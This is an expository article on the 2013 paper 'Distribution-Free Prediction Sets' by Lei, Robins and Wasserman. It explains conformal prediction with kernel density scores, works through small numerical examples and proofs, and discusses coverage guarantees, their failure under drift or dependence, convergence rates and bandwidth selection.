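# Distribution-Free Prediction Sets: the 2013 paper by Jing Lei, James Robins and Larry Wasserman

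## The prediction problem and the two methods the paper joined

A prediction set is a region, computed from past data, that should contain the next observation with a stated probability. For example, a manufacturer who has measured a few hundred parts might want limits that will contain the next part's measurement with 90% probability. Textbook methods usually assume that the data follow a particular distribution, most often the normal, and if that assumption is wrong, their limits can miss the stated probability. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets*, Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2013) gave a method that needs no such assumption. If the distribution is smooth, the method also produces a region close to the smallest possible.

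Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and James Robins worked in epidemiology and biostatistics at Harvard. They posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv in November 2011, under the title *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions*. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* received the paper in March 2012, put it online on 21 December and printed it in March 2013 (volume 108, pages 278–287). The paper claims that its prediction region contains the next observation with at least the chosen probability, for every distribution and every sample size. Its claim about the region's size is weaker, because the size is near-optimal only under smoothness conditions and as the amount of data grows.

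### The problem

The data are n observations Y₁, …, Yₙ, drawn independently from one unknown distribution P. Each observation is a list of d numbers: a single measurement when d = 1, a point in the plane when d = 2. From these the statistician computes a region Cₙ, and then one more observation arrives from the same distribution. The requirement is

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the user will accept, say 0.1 for a 90 percent set. The probability on the left is the coverage. It averages over the past sample as well as the new observation, since both are random. A method has finite-sample validity if its coverage is at least 1 − α for every distribution P and every n.

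The whole space is always a valid prediction set, because it contains every observation, so a useful set must also be small. Lei and colleagues measure size by volume (Lebesgue measure), which is length in one dimension and area in two. Their benchmark is the oracle set, the smallest region with probability 1 − α, which can be found only by someone who knows P. They call a prediction set efficient when it is close to the oracle set, and they measure the distance by the volume of the region that belongs to one set but not the other.

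The oracle set has a simple form. Suppose P has a density p, and let L(t) be the density level set at cutoff t, the region where p is at least t. Raising t shrinks the region. The oracle set is L(t) at the highest cutoff that still leaves probability 1 − α inside. (The printed formula has an infimum where it needs a supremum.)

No region with probability at least 1 − α is smaller than the level set L with probability exactly 1 − α. If C is any other such region, the part of C outside L has at least as much probability as the part of L outside C. Since the density is below t outside L and at least t inside it, the part of C outside L must also be at least as large as the part of L outside C. C is therefore at least as large as L. The argument requires the density to have no flat stretch exactly at the cutoff t, since otherwise there might be no level set with probability exactly 1 − α.

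Suppose the density has two peaks, with half the observations coming from a normal distribution centred at −5 and half from one centred at 5, both with standard deviation 1. The shortest single interval with probability 0.9 runs from about −6.28 to 6.28. It is 12.6 units long, and most of that length is the nearly empty stretch between the peaks. The level set excludes this stretch and consists of two intervals, each extending 1.645 either side of its peak, for a total length of 6.6. A method that can only return single intervals cannot find this region, which is about half the size of the best interval.

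### Tolerance regions and level sets before 2013

Statisticians had been building regions of this sort for seventy years, mostly calling them tolerance regions. Samuel Wilks laid the foundations in 1941. He was responding to a need expressed by Walter Shewhart, the originator of statistical quality control, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008). Wilks's interval runs from the r-th smallest value in a sample of n observations to the r-th largest. The share of the population inside the interval varies from sample to sample, but for any continuous population distribution it follows a beta distribution with parameters n − 2r + 1 and 2r.

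With 19 observations and r = 1, the interval runs from the smallest value to the largest. The 19 points divide the line into 20 gaps, each holding one twentieth of the population on average. The interval contains 18 of these gaps, so its average content, which is the coverage defined above, is 90 percent.

A buyer of machine parts may want a stronger guarantee than average coverage. *Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (Li and Liu, 2008) sets out the two standard definitions. A β-expectation tolerance region contains a share β of the population on average, while a β-content region contains at least β with a stated confidence. The 2013 paper uses the average requirement. The interval from 19 observations meets that requirement for 90 percent, but under the beta distribution of its coverage, it has only a 58 percent chance of containing at least 90 percent of the population. Raising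 that chance to 95 percent with the same rule takes 46 observations.

Abraham Wald extended these limits to several dimensions in 1943 by applying Wilks's rule to one coordinate after another, which yields boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, modified the limits to hold for any distribution, continuous or not. Tukey (1947), in *Non-Parametric Estimation II. Statistically Equivalent Blocks and Tolerance Regions*, allowed other shapes. He showed many ways to use a sample of n to divide the space into n + 1 blocks whose probabilities behave like those of the gaps between sample points on a line. The user picks a function that orders the points, then joins as many blocks as the target coverage requires.

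Prediction sets in this line of work have exact coverage, but they can be larger than necessary. The statistician has to choose the ordering function before seeing the data, and nothing in the theory ties that choice to the shape of the distribution. For example, a box around a diagonal cloud of points has the right coverage but includes a lot of empty space.

Other statisticians started from the level set. In 1980 S. K. Chatterjee and N. K. Patra proposed a "plug-in" method, which estimates the density from the sample and uses a level set of the estimate in place of the true one. They proved that the volume of the region where their set and the oracle set differ shrinks to zero as n grows. Rob Hyndman's 1996 method for highest density regions works similarly and became a standard tool. Hyndman's R documentation, *hdr {hdrcde}*, describes a version that estimates the density from data and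 returns the endpoints of every interval in the region, so two peaks can give two intervals. These methods adapt to the shape of the distribution and are quick to compute, but their coverage reaches the target only in the limit and isn't guaranteed for a sample of 100.

Li and Liu tried to let the data choose the shape in Tukey's scheme. They ranked points by depth, a measure of how central a point is, and the region kept the deepest part of the sample. One version of depth, for points in the plane, is the share of all triangles with corners at sample points that contain the given point. If the true depth function were known, the probability contained in the region would follow Wilks's beta law exactly. In practice, Li and Liu had to estimate depth from the sample, and the exact law no longer applied because a sample point is a corner of some of the triangles that contain it, while a new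 point is not. They could then prove correct coverage only in the limit of large samples, although in their simulations with 300 observations coverage averaged between 90.0 and 90.1 percent against a target of 90. They proved that the region has minimal size for elliptical distributions, whose density contours are concentric ellipses.

They also disagreed with the level-set school about what a good region is. They considered a region in several pieces undesirable in practice, and counted it as an advantage that theirs is always connected. Their example was a two-dimensional exponential distribution, whose density is highest in the corner at the origin. The smallest region has to include that corner, but theirs leaves it out because points there are far from the centre of the data and may count as extreme. This preference is reasonable for an engineer setting limits around a normal product.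 Lei and colleagues, however, want to catch the next observation in as little space as possible, so their region should include the corner and leave out the gap between two peaks.

By 2011, existing methods either guaranteed coverage in finite samples but had no proof that their prediction sets were small, or had such a proof but guaranteed coverage only as the sample size grew to infinity. Lei and colleagues wrote in the paper's first version that, to their knowledge, no earlier method had combined finite-sample validity with explicit rates of convergence.

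### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction came from machine learning. Vladimir Vovk, who had been a student of the probabilist Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, moved to Royal Holloway, University of London, in June 1996. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025), Vovk recalls that his discussions that summer with Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik led to the method. Kolmogorov's theory of randomness deals with how typical a finite sequence is of independent draws from one source. Vovk applied this idea to prediction by attaching each possible next value to the data in turn and checking which of the completed sequences still look typical. The ideal measure of typicality involves constants that the theory leaves unspecified, so it has no direct practical use, and conformal prediction replaces it with a simple computable score.

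Gammerman gave perhaps the first public account of conformal prediction in his inaugural lecture in December 1997. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik and a 1999 paper by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders as the earliest works on the method. The 1998 version used a very crude score based on the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on only some of the data points. Those points scored 1 and all others scored 0. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the full theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, and Shafer and Vovk published a shorter account, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, in 2008.

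The usual task in this literature was sequential classification or regression. Objects arrive one at a time, each with some known features, and the method predicts a set of labels for the new object, then receives the true label. Shafer and Vovk emphasized that, in the long run, a sequence of 95 percent sets will be wrong no more than about 5 percent of the time, even though each prediction reuses the data behind earlier ones. They also covered the simpler case that Lei, Robins and Wasserman later took up, in which there are no features and predictions use only past values. Shafer and Vovk included it mainly because it makes the algorithm easy to explain, and remarked that it "may seem relatively uninteresting".

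### The rank argument

Conformal prediction assumes that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, and some dependent observations are too. For example, suppose someone picks one of two coins with different biases at random and tosses it twice. The tosses are dependent, because the result of the first changes the probabilities for the second, but they are exchangeable, because heads then tails is exactly as likely as tails then heads.

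The method decides on each candidate value y separately:

1. Add y to the data as a provisional observation number n + 1.
2. Give each of the n + 1 points a conformity score, a number saying how well the point fits in with the whole collection. Higher means a better fit. The scoring rule must ignore the order of the points in the collection.
3. Compute the conformal p-value of y, the share of all n + 1 scores, its own included, that are no higher than its own.
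4. Keep y if the p-value is greater than α.

The prediction set consists of all the values kept. (Shafer and Vovk score strangeness instead of fit, which reverses the inequalities and changes nothing else.)

If n = 19, α = 0.1 and no two scores are equal, the candidate's score is one of twenty. The candidate's p-value is 1/20 if its score is the lowest and 2/20 if it is the second lowest. Neither exceeds 0.1, so the rule drops the candidate in both cases. If its score is the third lowest, its p-value is 3/20 and the rule keeps it, as it does for any higher score.

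When the candidate is the true next value, all twenty points come from the same source and the scoring rule treats them alike, so the last point is equally likely to hold any of the twenty ranks. It has one of the two lowest ranks with probability 2/20. The set therefore misses the next observation one time in ten, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The general proof has the same two steps. Let k be the largest whole number not above (n + 1)α. The rule drops a point if at most k of the n + 1 scores, including its own, are at or below its score. At most k points can be dropped, because the highest-scoring dropped point has all the other dropped points at or below it. Ties can only reduce this number. By exchangeability, the next observation is as likely to be dropped as any other point, so the chance of dropping it is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

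The rule printed in the 2013 paper is slightly more conservative. It keeps a candidate whose p-value is at least k/(n + 1), so with 19 observations it keeps a candidate with the second-lowest score, and coverage rises to 95 percent. The two rules always differ by a single rank, which matters less as n grows. Under either rule, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), so with eight observations or fewer a 90 percent set is the whole space.

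The method is a form of hypothesis testing. Each candidate is a hypothesis about the next value, and the prediction set contains the hypotheses that the test does not reject at level α. Fraser and Guttman had already shown in *Tolerance Regions* (1956) that finding a good region with a given average content reduces to finding a good test. Vovk noted in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that the older regions are a special case of the newer method. For example, the twenty points (the 19 observations and the candidate) can each be scored by their position counted from the nearer end of the sorted list. The smallest and largest values tie for the lowest score, with a p-value of 2/20. The rule keeps only p-values above 0.1, so it drops any candidate that would become a new minimum or maximum. This leaves the interval between the smallest and largest of the 19 observations,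 which is Wilks's interval.

The proof requires only symmetry, so the set is valid whether the score is good or bad. If every point gets the same score, every p-value equals 1 and the prediction set is the whole space, which is valid but useless. The set's efficiency therefore depends entirely on the choice of score. Lei and colleagues followed the level-set tradition and scored each point by the estimated density there. In the 2011 version, they reasoned that the best way to order the points is by the density itself.

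## Building the set from a density estimate, and what its coverage guarantee means

### Scoring points by estimated density

A kernel density estimate puts a small bump on each observation and averages the bumps. A function K, the kernel, gives the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. With n observations in d dimensions, the estimated density at a point u is

p̂(u) = [K((u − Y₁)/h) + … + K((u − Yₙ)/h)] / (nhᵈ).

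Where many observations lie close together, their bumps pile up and the estimate is high.

To test a candidate y, Lei and colleagues give y a bump too. The estimate becomes

p̂ʸ(u) = (n/(n + 1)) p̂(u) + K((u − y)/h) / ((n + 1)hᵈ).

The conformity score of each of the n + 1 points is p̂ʸ evaluated at that point, and the ranks of these scores determine the p-value of y as before.

The density estimate includes a bump for the candidate because it includes one for every past observation. Without it, a new observation would tend to look less typical than the old ones, even if it came from the same distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes this problem for fitted models in general. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so the scores of the training points and the new point are not comparable unless the model is also trained on the new point.

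Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer's book leaves each point out of the fit when scoring it. With a kernel density estimate this makes no difference, because it lowers every point's score by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. With other scores it can matter a great deal. *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data* (Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2013) shows this for a score that measures how close a point is to the nearest of several cluster centres. If the fit includes the candidate point, a candidate far from all the data gets its own cluster centre and therefore the best possible score, so the prediction set extends to infinity.

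In 2011 the argument that density is the best way to order points relied on the shape of the oracle set. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove a finite-sample version in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. Among all methods whose coverage is at least 1 − α for every exchangeable distribution, if the data come from a density p that is positive everywhere, the one with the smallest average volume is the conformal method that scores points by p itself, with a random rule for ties. In practice p is unknown and has to be estimated.

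A poor estimate does not break the coverage guarantee, because the rank argument requires only symmetry and a sum of bumps does not depend on the order of the points. A bad bandwidth therefore affects only the size of the set. The distribution doesn't need a density either. The formula for p̂ʸ uses only the positions of the points, so it also works for whole-number counts, and Lei and colleagues noted in the 2011 version that the region is still valid without a density. The user has to fix the bandwidth in advance, or compute it from all n + 1 points in a way that ignores their order. Trying several bandwidths on the same data and keeping the smallest set can invalidate the guarantee.

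### An example with nine observations

This example uses the observations 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 3.0 and 3.5, with α = 0.2 and h = 1. The kernel is a triangle, K(u) = 1 − |u| for u between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so each point contributes 1 at its own location, 0.8 at a distance of 0.2, and nothing at a distance of 1 or more. The table gives the sum of the bumps at each point, before and after adding each of three candidates. Dividing the sums by (n + 1)h = 10 would turn them into density estimates without changing their ranking.

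| Point | No candidate | Candidate 3.2 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1.0 (each) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (each) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 (each) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| The candidate | – | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| p-value | – | 3/10 | 1/10 | 2/10 |

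The candidate 3.2 lies between two observations and scores higher than both, so its p-value is 3/10 and the rule keeps it. The candidate 2 is a full bandwidth from its nearest neighbours, so only its own bump contributes to its score. That score is the lowest of the ten, so the rule drops the candidate.

Repeating the calculation for every candidate gives the whole set. Near the two right-hand observations, at 3.0 and 3.5, a candidate must score at least as high as both of them to reach a p-value of 3/10. It scores at least as high as the observation at 3.0 only if it lies within 0.5 of 3.5, and at least as high as the observation at 3.5 only if it lies within 0.5 of 3.0, so this part of the set runs from 3.0 to 3.5. On the left, a candidate needs a score of at least 1.5, which it has from −0.65 to 1.65. The prediction set is these two intervals, with a total length of 2.8.

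Extreme bandwidths also give valid sets, but larger ones. With h = 0.05, the bumps around the original observations no longer reach one another. No candidate can then score lower than an isolated observation, so the set is the whole line. With h = 10, the bumps are so wide that the two groups merge, and the set is a single interval from −1.375 to 3.0.

### A correction of one rank

The candidate 3.6 has a p-value of 2/10, which equals α. The strict rule drops it, because that rule keeps only candidates with p-values above α. The rule printed in the 2013 paper also keeps candidates with p-values equal to its cutoff k/(n + 1), where k is again (n + 1)α rounded down. The cutoff here is 2/10, so the printed rule keeps 3.6 and everything else between 2.5 and 4.0, which increases the total length of the set from 2.8 to 3.8.

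The printed rule is more conservative than necessary. It drops a candidate only when its score is the lowest of the ten, so its coverage is at least 90 percent when the user asked for 80. Just before the definition, Lei and colleagues state that the p-value of the true next observation is at or below the cutoff with probability at most α. A rule could therefore drop every candidate whose p-value is at or below the cutoff and still reach the requested coverage, but theirs drops only those with p-values strictly below it.

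With small samples the difference can be drastic. The paper illustrates the method with 20 observations and α = 0.05, so (n + 1)α = 1.05, k = 1 and the cutoff is 1/21. No p-value can be below 1/21, so the printed rule keeps the whole line. But the authors plot the length of the set against the bandwidth and choose the shortest set, so they must have computed it with a different rule.

Later papers by the same group differ on this point. Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman keep points whose p-value is at least α, and so do the Carnegie Mellon lecture notes *Conformal Prediction*. Since p-values are multiples of 1/(n + 1), this rule agrees with the strict one unless (n + 1)α is a whole number. It would give sensible sets for the paper's 20 observations, but would still keep 3.6 in the example above. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) use a rule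 based on ranks. When there are no ties, this rule is equivalent to the strict one, and they prove that its coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The strict inequality appears in both Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* and the 2026 paper by Tibshirani and colleagues.

The upper bound does not always apply to density scores, which can tie even when the data are continuous. In the example, 3.0 and 3.5 have no other points within distance 1, so both score 1.5, and they would still tie at any other spacing below 1. Ties can only raise coverage, and breaking them at random restores the bound.

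### The sandwich lemma

The conformal set has no simple formula, because the density estimate changes with every candidate. Lei and colleagues enclose it between two level sets of the ordinary estimate p̂, which uses the past data alone. Let c be the k-th lowest value of p̂ among the n observations, with k at least 1, and let ψ be the difference between the largest and smallest values of the kernel. The inner and outer sets are

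L− = {y : p̂(y) ≥ c},

L+ = {y : p̂(y) ≥ c − ψ/(nhᵈ)}.

The sandwich lemma states that if the kernel is highest at zero, the conformal set contains L− and lies inside L+.

The proof compares the candidate's score with that of an observation Yᵢ. From the formula for p̂ʸ,

p̂ʸ(y) − p̂ʸ(Yᵢ) = (n/(n + 1)) [p̂(y) − p̂(Yᵢ)] + [K(0) − K((Yᵢ − y)/h)] / ((n + 1)hᵈ).

**Inner set.** Suppose y is in L−, and compare it with any of the k observations with the lowest values of p̂. The first bracket is at least zero because p̂(y) ≥ c, and the second is at least zero because the kernel is highest at zero. So y scores at least as high as each of these k observations. Including y's own score, at least k + 1 scores are no higher than y's. The p-value of y is therefore at least (k + 1)/(n + 1), which is greater than α, so y stays in the prediction set under the strict rule.

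To show that the outer set L+ contains the prediction set, suppose y is outside L+, and take any observation whose p̂ is at least c. Then p̂(y) − p̂(Yᵢ) is less than −ψ/(nhᵈ), so the first term is less than −ψ/((n + 1)hᵈ). The second term is at most ψ/((n + 1)hᵈ), so the sum is negative. The candidate y therefore scores strictly below every such observation, and at most k − 1 observations score at or below it. Including the candidate itself, the count is at most k, so the p-value is at most k/(n + 1) and the strict rule drops the candidate.

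The outer half of the lemma can fail because the printed rule keeps a candidate whose p-value is exactly k/(n + 1). In the nine-point example with α = 0.1, k is 1 and the printed rule keeps the whole line, while L+ consists of two intervals with a total length of 3.8. The error in the paper's proof is that it counts the k − 1 observations but not the candidate. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) restates the result correctly. It keeps candidates with p-values of at least α and takes the cutoff from the observation ranked ⌊nα⌋ (nα rounded down) instead of ⌊(n + 1)α⌋. A candidate outside the resulting L+ has a p-value of at most ⌊nα⌋/(n + 1), which is always below α.

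With α = 0.2, as before, the two sets are easy to find by hand. The second-lowest sum of bumps among the observations is 1.5, and the correction is 1 on the same scale. L− is the region where the nine bumps add up to at least 1.5, and L+ the region where they add up to at least 0.5:

| Set | Left interval | Right interval | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L− | −0.36 to 1.36 | 3.0 to 3.5 | 2.22 |
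| Conformal set (strict rule) | −0.65 to 1.65 | 3.0 to 3.5 | 2.80 |
| L+ | −0.65 to 1.65 | 2.5 to 4.0 | 3.80 |

Because L+ contains a valid set, it is also valid for every distribution and sample size. This holds even for kernels that do not peak at zero, since the outer half of the proof does not use that condition. L+ is also simpler to compute, without rescoring the data for every candidate. The statistician fits one density estimate, sorts the observations by it, lowers the cutoff by a known amount and draws a single contour.

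L− is essentially the older plug-in set, and it has no such guarantee. If the kernel falls to zero away from its peak, ψ equals K(0), and the correction ψ/(nhᵈ) is exactly the height of the bump that one observation adds to p̂ at its own location. L+ subtracts this bump from an observation's estimated density before comparing it with that of a new point, which has no bump in p̂. L− doesn't subtract it, so new points are less likely to be included. With h = 0.05 in the example, L− contains only the nine observations and would almost never contain a new value from a continuous distribution, while L+ is the whole line. At more reasonable bandwidths, the shortfall in coverage is much smaller, though it still appears in the paper's simulations. The correction matters less as more observations fall within a bandwidth of one another, because one bump is then a small part of the total.

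### Coverage on average and coverage for a given sample

*Cross-conformal predictors* (2012) calls conformal sets "expectation tolerance regions" because their coverage guarantee holds on average over samples. If half of all samples gave sets that contain 85 percent of the population and the other half gave sets that contain 95 percent, coverage would be 90 percent, but half the users would have a set that contains less than 90 percent of the population.

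The stronger guarantee, that of the β-content regions described earlier, puts a stated confidence τ on the set's content, the share of the population it contains:

P(content of Cₙ ≥ 1 − α) ≥ τ.

The guarantee a user needs depends on how they will use the set. A manufacturer who computes limits from one sample and applies them to the next 10,000 parts has good reason to want the stronger guarantee, because if the sample gives limits that are too narrow, the excess errors will continue through the whole run. For a single prediction, average coverage is the relevant probability.

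Vovk proved a guarantee of the stronger kind for the split version of conformal prediction, which builds the score from one part of the data and ranks only the other part. If m observations are in the second part and the target error rate is ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set's true error rate is at most

ε + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

With m = 999 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 8.9 percent. Vovk's sharper version, based on the binomial distribution, lowers it to about 6.2 percent. He tried the method on a collection of emails, with 999 messages in the second part and a target error rate of 5 percent. Over eight random splits, the error rate on 1,000 test messages ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 percent. Some of that variation comes from the test messages, but the range roughly indicates how far a single run can be from the target.

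The proof works because the score is fixed before the second part of the data is used. In the full method of the 2013 paper, the score changes with each candidate and depends on every observation. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* left open whether full conformal prediction has a similar guarantee, and suggested that there might be no universal result. The later *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* includes a hardness result for this kind of coverage.

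Average coverage implies a weak form of the stronger guarantee. If a set misses at most 1 percent of the population on average, then by Markov's inequality the chance that a particular set misses 10 percent or more is at most one in ten. A user who wants 90 percent confidence that the set covers at least 90 percent of the population can therefore ask for 99 percent average coverage. This works for any distribution, but the set may be much larger than necessary.

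### When the guarantee fails

Coverage is guaranteed for every distribution, but only if the past observations and the next one are exchangeable. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the test behind the conformal set as a test of this assumption. If the sequence is not exchangeable, the test may reject the true next value with probability well above α.

Drift is a common cause, for example when a cutting tool wears down and the parts it makes become steadily larger. In an extreme case, suppose the measurements are 1, 2, ..., 9, in that order, and the next one is 10. With the triangular kernel, h = 3 and α = 0.2, the bumps add up to 2 at 1 and 10, and to more than 2 at the values between them. The value 10 therefore ties with 1 for the lowest score, so its p-value is 2/10 and the strict rule drops it. If the trend continues and the user adds each new value to the data before predicting again,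 the method misses every time, when it should miss at most one time in five.

A change in the process can also raise coverage above the target. If the process starts out erratic and then settles down, the early observations make the set wide and the later ones fall well inside it. The set is then larger than the current state of the process requires.

Dependence can break the guarantee even when every observation has the same distribution. Suppose a clinic has 50 blood pressure readings from each of three patients, and the next reading comes from a fourth. Readings from the same patient are similar, so the 150 readings form three clusters, and the new patient's reading may well lie outside all of them. The method treats the new reading as interchangeable with the other 150, but the clinic has information about only three people. If the next reading came from one of those three, chosen at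 random, it would be much more likely to fall inside the set.

More data of the same kind does not fix either problem. A thousand readings from each of the three patients would describe those patients more precisely but give no better idea of how much patients differ from one another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* covers modified methods for some of these situations, including weighted versions for shifts between past and new data and online versions for arbitrary sequences.

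## How close the set comes to the smallest possible one

### The loss and the two assumptions

Unlike the coverage guarantee, a guarantee about size needs assumptions about the distribution. Lei and colleagues write the loss of a prediction set C, its distance from the oracle set C*, as

R(C) = μ(C △ C*),

where μ is volume and C △ C* is the symmetric difference, the region in only one of the two sets. For a standard normal distribution, the 90 percent oracle set runs from −1.645 to 1.645. The interval from −1.545 to 1.745 has the same length, but its loss is 0.2, because it omits a stretch of 0.1 at one end and adds one at the other.

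Assumption A1 is that the density p is Hölder smooth of order β. For β up to 1, this means p changes by at most a constant times δ^β over a distance δ. For higher β, p must have derivatives, and its Taylor polynomial at any point must be accurate to within a constant times δ^β at distance δ. A density with a sharp corner has β no higher than 1, and a normal density satisfies the condition for every β. The kernel must also suit β, and for β above 2 it must take some negative values.

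Assumption A2, the γ-exponent condition, concerns the density near the oracle set's cutoff t. For some positive constants c₁, c₂ and ε₀, and every ε between −ε₀ and ε₀,

c₁|ε|^γ ≤ |P(p(Y) ≤ t + ε) − α| ≤ c₂|ε|^γ.

The upper bound limits how much probability lies where the density is close to t. It rules out a flat stretch at the cutoff, where a tiny error in the estimated density could move a large region in or out of the set. The lower bound requires at least some probability where the density is close to t, so the density cannot be too steep there. This matters because the method estimates the cutoff from the density values at the observations, and the estimate would be poor if few of those values were near t.

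Usually γ = 1, as when the density crosses the cutoff with a nonzero slope all along the boundary. If a one-dimensional density levels off as it crosses, as x³ does at zero, γ is 1/3 and the boundary is harder to locate. In the earlier example with two normal peaks, A2 holds with γ = 1 at 90 percent coverage, but it fails for every γ at the single, much higher coverage level where the two intervals meet. The two assumptions also restrict each other. For example, when β is at least 1, γ cannot exceed 1, because the density cannot change fast enough near the boundary.

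### The convergence rate

A larger bandwidth h blurs the density estimate more, which causes an error of order h^β, while a smaller one leaves more random error, whose largest value is of order √(log n/(nhᵈ)). The two errors are of equal order when h is proportional to (log n/n)^(1/(2β+d)), and the largest error of the density estimate is then of order (log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)).

With this bandwidth, Theorem 3.3 bounds the error in the estimated cutoff by a constant times

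(log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)) + (log n/n)^(1/(2γ)).

The first term is the error of the density estimate. The second comes from the difference between the share of the sample inside a level set and the set's true probability, which is of order √(log n/n). Under A2, an error of v in probability becomes an error of order v^(1/γ) in the cutoff.

Theorem 3.4 then bounds the loss. For any λ > 0 there are constants B and B′ such that, except with probability of order n^(−λ),

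R(C) < B (log n/n)^(βγ/(2β+d)) + B′ (log n/n)^(1/2).

The bound applies to L−, L+ and, by the sandwich lemma, the conformal set between them.

The proof first shows that mistakes can occur only where the true density is close to the cutoff t. Let r be the largest error of the density estimate and s the error of the estimated cutoff. If the true density at a point is above t + r + s, the estimated density there is above the estimated cutoff, so the set correctly includes the point. Similarly, the set correctly leaves out any point where the true density is below t − r − s. Every mistake therefore lies where the true density is within r + s of t. By A2, the probability of that region is at most of order (r + s)^γ. The density there is at least t/2 once n is large, so the region's volume is at most 2/t times its probability. Substituting the bounds on r and s gives the two terms of the theorem.

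For the standard normal distribution, the density at the cutoff is 0.103. If r + s is 0.01, every misplaced point lies within about 0.06 of −1.645 or 1.645.

L+ has a lower cutoff than L−, but the difference, ψ/(nhᵈ), shrinks at least as fast as the square of the density error, so it does not affect the rate. Lei and colleagues add that the density needs its full smoothness only near the boundary of the oracle set. Elsewhere less smoothness is enough, since the estimate only has to put each point on the correct side of the cutoff.

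The rate depends heavily on the dimension d. The table shows this for β = 2 and γ = 1, ignoring logarithms.

| Dimension | Exponent of the loss | Data needed to halve the loss | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/5 | 5.7 times as much | 320 times |
| 2 | 1/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 3 | 2/7 | 11 times | 3,200 times |
| 10 | 1/7 | 128 times | 10 million times |

The loss shrinks faster when the density is smoother. With β = 4 in ten dimensions, the exponent is 2/9, and halving the loss takes about 23 times the data instead of 128 times. But when γ = 1, the exponent stays below 1/2 no matter how smooth the density is, so halving the loss always takes more than four times the data.

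### Is this the best possible rate?

Theorem 3.4 gives an upper bound on the loss. Lei and colleagues do not prove the lower bound needed to show that no method could do better. They compare their rate with a result by Rigollet and Vert. *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* (2009) studies level sets at a cutoff fixed in advance. When γβ ≤ 1, every method's worst-case expected loss in that problem is at least a constant times (log n/n)^(βγ/(2β+d)). Rigollet and Vert also showed that a method based on a kernel density estimate attains this rate.

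The first term in Theorem 3.4 matches the rate for estimating a level set at a known cutoff, including the logarithm. A prediction set's cutoff depends on the unknown density, so it must be estimated too, but this doesn't change the rate when the first term dominates.

The comparison is weaker evidence that the rate is optimal because Rigollet and Vert's lower bound doesn't cover the class of distributions in Theorem 3.4. Their proof uses densities that equal the cutoff exactly over most of a cube, with small bumps and dips in a few places. A2 excludes these densities because they are flat at the cutoff. Some method might therefore have a faster rate on the smaller class that Theorem 3.4 covers.

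In 2011, Lei and colleagues were more cautious, writing that Rigollet and Vert's construction works only for cutoffs close to 1 and so has "only limited application" to useful values of α. For β = γ = 1 and certain shapes of level set, they instead relied on a 1997 bound by Alexandre Tsybakov to claim optimality up to a logarithmic factor. They left the caveat out of the 2013 paper and wrote that the rate matches Rigollet and Vert's. Ohn (2026) has since given the more cautious claim better support. In *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets*, he proved a lower bound of order n^(−β/(2β+d)) under a two-sided condition similar to A2 with γ = 1, for the related problem in which each observation comes with known features.

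When βγ/(2β + d) exceeds 1/2, the square-root term dominates and the rates no longer match. Lei and colleagues say they do not know whether this term can be removed. The gap affects few distributions, because under A1 and A2 it occurs only in one dimension with β below 1/2, which means a very jagged density. With β = 0.4 and γ = 2.5, the exponent is 5/9 for a known cutoff and 1/2 in Theorem 3.4.

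### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth in the theorem depends on β, which the user does not know, and the theorem gives only its order of magnitude. Standard methods for choosing a bandwidth aim for an accurate density estimate everywhere, while a prediction set needs accuracy mainly near its boundary. Lei and colleagues therefore choose the bandwidth by the volume of the resulting set:

1. Split the sample at random into two equal halves.
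2. Build a prediction set from the first half for each bandwidth on a list.
3. Select the bandwidth that gives the smallest set.
4. Build the final set from the second half, using that bandwidth.

The final set keeps its coverage guarantee because the second half of the data is not used to choose the bandwidth. However, the final set uses only half the data. With β = 2 and γ = 1 in two dimensions, halving the sample raises the bound on the loss by about 26 percent, regardless of how many bandwidths are on the list.

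In the 2011 version, Lei and colleagues also gave a method that uses all the data. It builds a set with error rate α/m for each of m bandwidths and returns the smallest. The chance that any of the m sets misses the next observation is at most α, so the smallest set is valid too. But with 20 bandwidths and α = 0.1, each set must have 99.5 percent coverage, and with fewer than 199 observations every set is the whole space. They preferred splitting the data for their simulations.

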